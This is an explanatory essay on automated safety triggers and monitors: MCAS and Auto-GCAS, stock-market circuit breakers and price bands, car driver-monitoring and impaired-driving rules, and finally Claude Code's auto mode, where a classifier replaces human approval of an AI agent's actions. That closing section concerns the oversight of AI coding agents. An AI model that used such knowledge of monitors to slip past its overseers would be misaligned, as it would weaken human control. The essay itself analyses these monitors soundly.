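*Sensing* passes this test easily. The vanes differed by 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by about 59 on the Ethiopian one, so a comparison between them with a limit of 5.5 degrees would have prevented MCAS from activating on either flight. Auto-GCAS's position and terrain data can also be wrong, but its engineers estimated those errors and allowed for them in the trigger. The designers of MCAS assumed the reading from one vane was correct. This was worse because airliners very rarely come near a stall with the flaps retracted, so even an uncommon sensor fault could account for a large share of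 all activations.

*Limits on repetition* would probably have been enough as well, since both crews corrected the first nose-down command. The more basic problem was that MCAS could not change the faulty reading that triggered it. When Auto-GCAS pulls an aircraft up, the predicted path moves away from the ground and the recovery ends. When a broken vane caused MCAS to push the nose down, the vane's reading stayed high however far the nose fell, so MCAS issued another command. An automatic rule that can repeat itself needs some sign that its action is having an effect. The direction of a mistaken command also matters. A needless pull-up by Auto-GCAS usually makes a pilot lose an attack run, whereas MCAS needlessly pushed the nose down just after take-off, close to the ground.

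Boeing's failure to tell pilots about MCAS explains less about the crashes than public anger might suggest. The crew that landed safely in Jakarta knew nothing about MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew crashed four months after Boeing had told airlines about it. Knowing about MCAS might well have saved Flight 610, whose captain spent several minutes countering a system that the manual did not describe. But the secrecy did the most damage earlier, during certification, when it kept regulators from examining the stronger version of MCAS and asking what would happen if a vane failed.

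Auto-GCAS and MCAS both had an override, but they differed in what happened to a pilot who didn't use it. Auto-GCAS protects a pilot who is unconscious, and its override is for the rare occasion when the system is wrong. With a failed vane, MCAS would crash the aircraft unless the crew identified the right emergency while many alarms were going off. The cut-out switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the electric trim that the pilots needed to reverse what it had done. On the previous generation of 737, one of the two switches had disabled only the automatic commands and left the pilots' own trim switches working, but Boeing changed this for the MAX.

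The last difference is who took part in setting the trigger. Pilots in the Auto-GCAS tests said when an intervention would be unwelcome, and their answers became a design requirement that ranked above preventing crashes. Boeing's test pilots also had a large role in MCAS. They found the low-speed handling poor, which led to the stronger version, and one of them found in the simulator how badly an unintended activation could go. But their evidence did not lead to any limit on unwanted interventions, and the airline pilots who would have to deal with one were not consulted, since they did not know the system existed.

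## Trading halts in stock markets

Stock exchanges halt trading according to public numerical rules. These rules are harder to design than the trigger for Auto-GCAS in one respect. The choice of trigger in Auto-GCAS has no effect on the ground, but share prices depend partly on what people and trading programs expect a halt to do, and both have had years to study the thresholds.

The United States has two main sets of rules for halting trading. *Market-wide circuit breakers* stop trading in all shares and share options when the market falls too far in a day. *Limit up-limit down* (LULD) bands keep the price of each share within a range around its recent average, and trigger a pause if the price stays at the edge of that range.

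### When the whole market stops

The market-wide rule is based on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. From 9:30 a.m., when regular trading opens, a computer system compares the index's value with the previous day's close every second.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the close at 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
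| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. No trader can override a halt, but many exchanges accept and cancel orders while it lasts. Trading in each share then resumes with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. The thresholds still apply in 2026, according to the investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator.

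These are fixed circuit breakers in Manheim's sense, but nobody calculated the percentages from the harm that false alarms and misses would cause. The exchanges arrived at them after setting some thresholds too low and others too high. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms, describes this history. After the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, the exchanges agreed to halt trading whenever it lost 250 points in a day, and for longer if it lost 400. In 1988, those were falls of 12% and 19%. But share prices rose, and by 1996 the same losses were about 4.5% and 7%.

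The exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points in early 1997. The first halt came that October, after a fall of only 4.54%, which the market had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. When trading resumed, prices fell to the second limit and the market closed early. The exchanges then switched to percentages and chose 10%, 20% and 30%. These limits were too high to halt trading during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes. In 2012 the exchanges settled on the present limits, in effect a compromise between the 1997 limits and the first percentages.

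### How a price band moves

During the flash crash, some stocks traded at one cent, but the market as a whole did not fall far enough to trigger a halt. The exchanges responded with rules for individual stocks, which became the limit up-limit down (LULD) bands in 2013.

The LULD Plan sets each band around a reference price, normally the average trade price over the past five minutes. The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%, and no sooner than 30 seconds after the last change. The band is 5% either side for some funds and for shares in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000 (an index of about 1,000 large companies), and 10% for most other shares. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands. The 5% bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

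Suppose a large company's shares are trading at about $50.

| Time | Event | Reference price | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | Trading is calm | $50.00 | $47.50–$52.50 |
| 11:04:00 | The five-minute average slips to $49.60, a change of 0.8% | $50.00 | $47.50–$52.50 |
| 11:05:00 | The average slips to $49.40, a change of 1.2% | $49.40 | $46.93–$51.87 |
| 11:06:10 | A burst of selling brings the lowest offer down to $46.93 | $49.40 | $46.93–$51.87 |
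| 11:06:25 | Shares are still on offer at $46.93, so a pause begins | None | None |
| 11:11:25 | An auction reopens trading at $46.20 | $46.20 | $43.89–$48.51 |

Between 11:06:10 and 11:06:25 the share is in a "limit state". People can still trade at $46.93 but not below it. If buyers had bought all the shares offered at that price within those 15 seconds, or sellers had withdrawn them, trading would have continued without a pause. More than 90% of limit states end in under five seconds, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), so the wait prevents many unnecessary pauses.

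The pause lasts at least five minutes. Under a change recorded in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), it continues until the exchange that lists the share reopens trading. Other exchanges may resume trading before then only if a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening. If a share is still paused in the last ten minutes of the trading day, the listing exchange goes straight to its closing auction.

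Because the band follows the price, it limits how fast a share can fall, but not how far. If a share loses 1% a minute and trades come evenly, its price stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average. The reference price can be another 1% out of date, so the share trades at most about 3.5% below it, which is inside the 5% band. After half an hour, the share would have lost about a quarter of its value without a pause. Any monitor that sets its baseline from recent data has this weakness, but here the designers intended it. The bands are meant to stop mistaken trades and momentary gaps in buying, and a steady fall may mean that the company is worth less. The market-wide rule does catch a slow decline, because it measures from a fixed point, the previous close.

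### Who proposes and approves the numbers

The exchanges propose changes together with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body. The SEC publishes each proposal for comment and decides whether to approve it. A committee with one representative from each exchange and one from FINRA runs the LULD plan. In 2019 the trade bodies for investment funds and brokers, along with one exchange, complained in a joint letter that the committee left out everyone else, and said that including others would reduce its conflicts of interest. The SEC replied that this was outside the scope of the amendment, but that its staff would consider it.

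Both sets of rules began as pilots. The SEC made the bands permanent in 2019 and the market-wide halts in 2022. Under the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the exchanges must analyse any market-wide halt within six months and review the rule whenever the market falls by more than 5%. The bands are tracked in quarterly statistics and reviewed yearly, and the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate them.

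Most recently, the exchanges proposed price bands for overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. (FindKnowDo, *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*). The SEC approved them as a temporary measure in August 2026 (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026). The exchanges will use data from this first phase to design longer-term protections.

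### 24 August 2015: a missed halt and a thousand pauses

On 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia, the market-wide halt failed to trigger even though prices had fallen more than 7%. The price bands triggered too often, pausing trading more than a thousand times.

The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility*, a staff research note, attributes the lack of a halt to how the index was calculated. SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, was down 7.8% by 9:35, but the index itself never fell by more than 5.2%. The index took each share's price only from the exchange that listed it, and the New York Stock Exchange, which opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, had opened just 38% of its S&P 500 companies by then. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. By luck, SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a halt might have done more harm than good. The index now uses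 prices from all exchanges.

InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 single-security pauses, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this safely if the fund or many of its holdings are paused or haven't opened, so they offer worse prices or withdraw. The fund's price then moves further from the value of its holdings, which can set off another pause. Trading in some funds paused again within a minute of reopening, according to the ICI, the funds' trade body.

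Most of the pauses also stopped prices from recovering. *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the asset manager BlackRock, reports 773 pauses at the upper limit and 505 at the lower one. At the time, the bands halved in width at 9:45, which that morning was during the rebound. Market firms later told the SEC that this narrowing got in the way of finding the right price.

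However, the pauses did not cause the original disorder. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) studied 926 exchange-traded funds. Of the 231 that paused, 180 had their first pause before 9:45, while the bands were still wide, so their prices were already swinging violently. Pauses were most common where trading volume had jumped and standing orders had become scarce. The funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved with it least, perhaps because investors sell them to get out of the whole market quickly.

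The exchanges then abolished the wide opening bands, so the bands no longer narrow at 9:45, and agreed to wait for the listing exchange's auction before resuming trading after a pause. Another amendment, already in preparation, corrected the first reference price of the day for securities that open without a trade. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses then became more than 75% less frequent. If the amendment caused that drop, most earlier pauses had come from a faulty reference price and not from real danger.

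### Four days in China

China introduced its own market-wide rule at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, moved 5% from the previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, the market closed for the day.

On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon, triggering a halt. Within about seven minutes of trading resuming, the index was down 7% and the market had closed. On 7 January, the index fell 5% in less than a quarter of an hour after the opening, and reached 7% a minute or two after the halt ended. The trading day lasted about half an hour, half of it spent in the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

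Investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Prices also kept falling later in January, after the rule was gone, so the rule can't explain the whole decline. But the last two percentage points of the fall came so quickly on both days that investors seem to have been rushing to sell before trading halted.

### The magnet effect

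Traders who expect a halt sell before it begins, and their selling brings it closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) gives the standard model. Traders in the model would normally spread a large order over time, because selling everything at once pushes down the price they get. When the price is close to the level that triggers a halt, they may be unable to sell the rest later, so they sell sooner. This makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely, even though each trader is acting sensibly.

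A simplified version shows what the effect depends on. Let $q$ be the probability that a halt begins before the trader has finished selling, $L$ the expected loss from being stuck with the shares, and $c$ the extra cost of selling everything now. Rushing pays when

$$q\,L > c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose rushing to sell costs a trader 0.3% of the value of the shares. If a halt would close the market for the day and being stuck would cost 3%, the trader should rush once the chance of a halt, $q$, exceeds 10%. If the halt would last 15 minutes and being stuck would cost 0.5%, $q$ has to exceed 60%. Each trader who rushes lowers the price a little, which raises $q$ for everyone else. The prospect of a long halt can set off this chain of selling while the price is still some way from the level that triggers the halt, but the prospect of a short one may never do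 so.

Borrowing can produce the same result. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing model investors who have borrowed to buy shares. These investors can't reduce their positions while the market is shut, so they have to sell beforehand to more pessimistic investors, who will pay less. In the model, the rule makes prices lower and more volatile, and the probability of reaching the threshold rises as the price approaches it.

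China's rule was close to the worst case in both models. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day. The US had made much the same mistake in 1997, when its second limit was only 200 index points beyond the first and also closed the market. The industry later concluded that this might have added to the selling after the first halt ended. Under the present US rule, a market that reopens after a 7% fall can drop about six more percentage points before the next halt, which again lasts only 15 minutes.

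### March 2020 as a test

The US thresholds set in 2012 first triggered halts in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four separate days as the coronavirus spread.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

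The halt mechanism worked. All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading in time, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The process was least automatic at CME, the exchange where S&P 500 futures trade. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Over the four days, about 4,400 contracts were traded during these delays.

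It is less clear whether the halts calmed traders. The MWCB Working Group thought they did, because prices were less volatile afterwards. The SEC approved the rule but called this evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came so soon after the opening that there was little earlier trading to compare with, and volatility usually falls after the first minutes of the day. DerivSource reports that a study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' own trade body, found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after the halts. The same objection applies to that study unless it shows what would have happened without a halt.

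The Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It argues mainly that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. This doesn't really test the theory, which is about how prices approach a threshold. On 16 March there was no approach to the 7% threshold to observe, because the index was down 7% one second after the opening. Better evidence against the effect comes from 18 March, when the index slid gradually for two hours before the halt, and from the afternoon of 16 March, when it came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold and did not cross it. However, the index had fallen by 6% on only five days since the LULD bands began, and on four of them it went on to fall by 7%, which would fit a magnet effect. With so few cases, all from the same panic, neither pattern proves much.

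Limits on single shares provide many more observations. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay, 2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share could not trade more than 7% above or below the previous close. It found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to an auction of a few minutes. The two markets differ in other ways, but the contrast matches the model's prediction that traders hurry when the limit could keep them from trading for the rest of the day, but not when the wait is short.

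### Public thresholds and the race to beat them

A secret threshold might weaken the magnet effect, since traders can't race to beat a number they don't know, but they would guess at it and learn a good deal from the first halt. Anyone who discovered it early could profit. A secret threshold would also be very hard to correct. Firms could complain about the narrowing of the bands at 9:45 because they knew the rule and could compare it with what had happened to their trades. If the 7% threshold had been secret in August 2015, few people outside the exchanges could have noticed that a halt was missing.

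The US rules instead keep the thresholds public and reduce what a trader gains by acting on them. The halts are short except after a 20% fall, the thresholds are far apart, and none of the short halts can begin in the last 35 minutes of the trading day, when a halt might prevent people from trading until the next day. Some European exchanges also add a little secrecy where it does no harm. Frankfurt's Xetra system, for example, ends its auctions at a random moment within a published window, so traders know the rule but can't time an order for the last instant.

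## Cars that monitor their drivers

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for long stretches of road, but the driver must keep watching and take over when the software makes a mistake. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. People do this job badly, because someone who has had nothing to correct for an hour tends to stop looking for errors. The car therefore monitors the driver. If the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel for too long, the car warns them, and it stops if the driver doesn't respond.

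A US law from 2021 orders regulators to require equipment that detects drunk or otherwise impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving, whether or not the car is automated. Five years later, regulators still have not issued the rule, mainly because nobody has built equipment that is accurate enough.

### Hands and eyes

Carmakers infer a driver's attention from the hands and eyes because nothing in a car can measure it directly. The older method uses a torque sensor in the steering column to detect the small forces a hand puts on the wheel. The sensor may miss a light grip and trigger a warning, and a weight hung from the rim can register as a hand. Newer cars add a camera and software that estimates which way the driver's head and eyes are pointing.

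The main international rule is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe. The EU, the UK and Japan apply UNECE's standards for assisted driving, but the United States does not. The regulation requires a partly automated car to check both hands and eyes. Drivers count as visually disengaged when they look away from every area that matters for driving. The manufacturer defines those areas but may not include the instrument panel. If the driver keeps looking away at more than 10 km/h, the car must respond no later than this:

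| Seconds since the driver looked away | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 | A visual request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration |
| 8 | A more intense request, always with a sound or vibration |
| 13 | An instruction to take over the steering immediately |
| 18 | The car begins bringing itself to a safe stop |

A driver who takes both hands off the wheel gets more time. The first request to put them back comes after 5 seconds, or 10 if the camera shows that the driver is watching the road. A sound or vibration follows within another 10 seconds, and the car begins to stop within 10 more. Manufacturers may act sooner or skip stages. If the driver looks away at 130 km/h, the car travels about 180 metres before the first eyes-on warning is due and 650 metres before it must begin to stop.

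A car whose software can propose lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane as it stops on a motorway, if that is safe. The driver can take back control at any time by braking, accelerating or steering, and overriding the steering may take no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. If the car starts such a stop more than once, it must disable the assistance until someone restarts the car. This penalty is mild because the driver can still drive by hand.

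Drivers, like traders, can learn a public threshold and stay just below it. Under the regulation, a driver's eyes may count as back on the road after 200 milliseconds. Someone who repeatedly looked at a phone for 4.8 seconds and then glanced up for 0.2 seconds would spend 96% of the time looking at the phone without reaching the 5-second limit. UNECE requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances away, for example by requiring a longer look at the road, but lets them decide how. A running total of time spent looking away would detect this pattern, as CUSUM detects a slow drift.

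### A warning in every new European car

Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU, including cars without any automation, have needed a distraction warning, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set out the technical requirements. A camera detects when the driver's gaze rests in a zone well below the windscreen that includes the driver's lap and usually the centre console. The car must warn the driver after 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and after 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Manufacturers may add 1.5 seconds for difficult conditions.

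This system only warns drivers, who can switch the warnings off until the next time someone starts the car. It may also stop warning them while partial automation with its own driver monitor is running. A driver looking at their lap at 100 km/h could therefore get a warning after 3.5 seconds when driving by hand, but only after 5 seconds when the car is steering. The longer limit makes some sense because an assisted car stays in its lane in the meantime, but it applies when drivers are most tempted to look away.

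### Who chose the times

Governments negotiate Regulation 171 in a UN working party, under pressure from carmakers. ETSC's *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025) describes the carmakers' push for hands-off driving. ETSC, a European road safety group, opposes hands-off driving for lack of evidence that it is safe. A first set of amendments, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), lets systems skip the requests to hold the wheel, but the working party limited hands-off driving to motorways for now.

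The UN body adopted a second set of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) reports that when delegates discussed the draft that January, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The chair of the task force replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems, which doesn't answer the question. Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving, combined with manoeuvres the car starts itself, comes too close to full automation.

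The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) points out that carmakers in Europe have no duty to report crashes involving assisted driving, so nobody knows how often drivers in those crashes were inattentive, or for how long.

### The Tesla recall

Carmakers in the United States do have to report such crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the country. The company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the recall, which it carried out with a wireless software update.

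The update made the warnings more prominent and Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, simpler to turn on and off. It added checks on the driver's attention when someone used Autosteer away from motorways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive would temporarily lose access to Autosteer. The update didn't restrict Autosteer to the roads for which Tesla had designed it.

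NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes. It concluded that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes, and that Tesla's monitoring had been too weak for such a permissive system. It then opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update were still crashing, and drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse some of it. In January 2025, ETSC said US regulators were still investigating hundreds of crashes possibly linked to Tesla's more advanced driving software, as well as Ford's BlueCruise.

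To show that the update failed, NHTSA would need crash rates per mile with Autosteer on, before and after the change. Crashes after the update aren't enough, since no warning would prevent all of them. Making parts of the update optional is a more obvious fault, because the drivers who most need a restriction are probably the least likely to choose it.

### Whether warnings keep drivers attentive

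Warnings change what drivers do with their hands and eyes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reported in 2024 on 14 people who had each borrowed a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, roughly half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. Most responded to the first reminder within seconds, and they let fewer warnings escalate as the weeks passed. But they also learned when to expect warnings and spent more of the time between them looking away or doing other things, so the drop in escalated warnings did not show that they were becoming more attentive.

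Tesla's sensor in that study measured torque on the wheel. A camera that tracks gaze should be harder to satisfy without looking at the road, but looking isn't always enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then a stationary car or a large bag appeared in the lane, and the automation did not react. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it, even though the researchers had told some of them about the system's limits.

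UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that current monitors cannot directly assess whether a driver is thinking about the road. Better cameras won't solve this, because the drivers in the experiment were attentive by every measure a camera can take. Auto-GCAS avoids the problem because it acts without the pilot's help, but a Level 2 warning works only if the driver looks up and realises that the car is about to make a mistake.

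### A law without a rule

Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law calls for a federal standard requiring new passenger cars to have technology that prevents impaired driving. The technology can monitor how someone drives and identify whether they "may be impaired", detect whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit (0.08 grams per decilitre in federal law), or do both. It must work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action from the people in the car, and it must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects impairment.

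Congress set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. By late October 2026, it had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule (Fix, 2026, *Kill-Switch Update*). The agency's February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), gives no date for one.

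According to that report, no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the limit. The most developed sensors come from a research programme that NHTSA and the car industry have run since 2008. One samples breath, and the other shines light into the skin of a finger. Several states are testing the breath sensor in official vehicles, but the driver still has to blow towards it. Cameras are already common, but carmakers mostly designed them to spot drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. When NHTSA asked for comments in 2024, its list of unsolved problems included telling these conditions apart, avoiding false positives and deciding what the car should do.

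NHTSA also has to write a test that any manufacturer can run and that gives a clear pass or fail. Such a test can't easily use drunk volunteers, so NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates an impaired person's breath. A camera system would need a different test, since it checks for the effects of alcohol on a face or on steering, and NHTSA has not yet worked out what to use.

Opponents in Congress have tried to stop the work by cutting its funding. In November 2023, the House of Representatives rejected an amendment from Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, by 229 votes to 201, according to The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve Kill Switch Mandate* (2023). Massie tried again on 22 January 2026 and lost by a wider margin, 268 to 164, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). Fifty-seven Republicans voted against him that time.

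Both amendments would have left section 24220 in the law without money to carry it out, so neither vote was on repeal. Two other Republicans have since drafted repeals, Roy in April (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, 2026) and Burlison in May (*Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, 2026). Fix, writing in October, still treats the mandate as binding on NHTSA.

### What 99.9% accuracy would mean

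NHTSA told Congress that Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and that even an impairment detector with 99.9% accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors. No existing detector is nearly that accurate. The agency also cited an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. These figures allow a rough calculation of what a 99.9% accurate detector would do if every car had one.

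If each episode of impaired driving counts as one trip, and the detector is right about 99.9% of both impaired and sober drivers, it would catch about 126.9 million impaired trips a year and miss 127,000. It would also wrongly stop 0.1% of the other 226.9 billion trips. That is about 227 million a year, or 620,000 a day, and roughly one a year for every licensed driver in the country. Because only about 1 trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver, 64% of the drivers stopped would be sober. The 227 million wrongful stops are more than twice the upper limit of "tens of millions", and NHTSA does not show how it reached its range.

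Whether so many errors would be acceptable depends on what each one costs. NHTSA estimates that deaths in crashes caused by alcohol cost society $165 billion in 2023. Dividing that by the number of sober trips stopped gives the average cost per wrongful stop at which the harm would equal the benefit. The table assumes throughout that the detector catches 99.9% of impaired trips and that the drivers it stops don't find another car.

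| Sober trips wrongly stopped | Number per year | Share of stops that are correct | Break-even cost of a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 billion | 5% | $73 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 36% | $730 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 85% | $7,300 |

These figures favour the technology more than the raw number of errors suggests. Most wrongful stops would mean a delay, a taxi fare or a missed appointment, which might well cost less than $730 on average. At 1 error in 100, the case looks much weaker, because a missed shift can easily cost someone more than $73. The table leaves out injuries, which would raise the benefit. It also doesn't account for the many years when most cars would be too old to have a detector, though that would reduce both wrongful stops and lives saved.

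Some wrongful stops would be much worse than the average. NHTSA estimates that alcohol caused about 11,700 of the deaths in 2023. With 227 million wrongful stops, the detector would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than about 1 in 19,000 of those stops killed someone, for example because they couldn't get to a hospital or froze in a car that wouldn't start. Such deaths seem unlikely to me to be common, but nobody has measured how often they would happen.

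The detector's errors would also be unevenly distributed. NHTSA says that error rates are still unacceptably high around the legal limit, where a driver at 0.07 looks much like one at 0.09. Wrongly stopping the driver at 0.07 does less harm than stopping someone who has had nothing to drink. But a camera system might instead fail repeatedly with the same people, such as those whose eye movements are unusual for medical reasons. One wrongful stop a year for everybody would be a nuisance, but the same number of stops concentrated in a small group could leave those people with cars they can't rely on.

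### Deaths, emergencies and data

In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was at or over the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all road deaths. Many of those killed had not chosen the risk. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports that Rana Abbas Taylor lost five relatives in 2019 when a driver at almost four times the limit hit their car. She now campaigns for the rule, and sees each request from carmakers for more time as a demand that more people die first.

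Massie answers that courts can order ignition interlocks, which require a breath sample before the car will start, for people convicted of drunk driving. NHTSA agrees that interlocks work for this group. But an interlock fitted after a conviction can't prevent the crash that led to the conviction. US police make roughly a million drunk-driving arrests a year, so more than 99% of the estimated 127 million annual episodes don't lead to an arrest.

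Carmakers object mainly to false alarms. Their trade association told NHTSA that even an error on 1 trip in 10,000 could keep thousands of sober people a day from driving. The agency's trip figure implies a higher number, about 62,000 a day. Supporters can reply that NHTSA has promised to minimise such errors and has not yet decided how accurate the equipment must be. The delay suggests that the agency takes the problem seriously.

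The objection about emergencies is harder to answer. Massie gives the example of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car then classifies her as impaired and shuts down. An alcohol sensor would not make that mistake, but a system that monitors steering might. NHTSA considers preventing a car from moving off likely to be effective, but warns that stopping one in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences. Regulation 171 accepts that danger because there is no safer option when a driver is unresponsive. But an impaired driver is usually still steering, so a sudden stop could increase the danger.

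The law lets a car "limit" driving instead of preventing it, so milder responses are possible. A car could cap its speed at 40 km/h, for instance, so that someone could still drive a sick child to hospital. Drunk drivers would also drive under the cap, but they would kill far fewer people at that speed.

Critics also fear surveillance. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has suggested that the law would let the government control people's cars, but the law's definition of the technology does not require remote control. The concern about data is better founded. Reason's *All New Cars Could Have Mandatory Surveillance Tech* (2026) notes that many new cars already send data to manufacturers and insurers, and argues that the mandate would add another tracker. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which helped draft the law, opposes any system that collects, stores or sells drivers' data, and the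 head of the industry's research partnership has said the data would never leave the vehicle.

Those assurances come from groups that won't write the rule. The EU put its limits into the technical requirements. A distraction monitor may not identify the driver, and it may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, within a closed system. NHTSA could do the same, and it lists privacy among the issues it must settle before proposing a rule.

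### Proving that you are sober

In remarks quoted in Blaze Media's *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars* (2026), Massie also asked whether a driver would appeal by pressing a button on the dashboard or by talking to an AI. Blaze Media's *A federal 'kill switch' for your car is coming* adds that the law requires no appeal, no time limit on a lockout and no review by a person. The lack of a guaranteed appeal is the strongest of the objections and the main difference from attention monitoring. A driver can end a mistaken eyes-on warning by looking at the road, but a sober driver whose car has judged them drunk has no similar way to correct the mistake, because they are already sober.

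The car could offer a conventional breath test to anyone it has stopped, and let them drive if they pass. The law requires passive detection, but its definition doesn't cover what may happen afterwards. If the breath test cleared 99% of sober drivers, and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, the 227 million wrongful stops would fall to about 2.3 million. Some drunk drivers would get a sober passenger to blow for them, though a passenger sober enough to pass could drive instead. The test wouldn't help people flagged by a camera as drowsy or ill, because it only measures alcohol.

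## Claude Code: a classifier in place of human approval

Cars monitor their drivers because people are bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. Developers have the same weakness when they supervise AI coding agents, but the AI company Anthropic has dealt with it differently. Its agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and it used to need the developer's approval before each such action. In *auto mode*, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 and began making the default that August, a classifier gives or withholds that approval instead.

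### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally displayed the command it was about to run and waited for the developer to approve or reject it, dozens or hundreds of times a day. Users approved 93% of these approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

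*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying close attention to what one approves when faced with a stream of such prompts. A high approval rate doesn't prove it, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. That difference is more suggestive of fatigue, though a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

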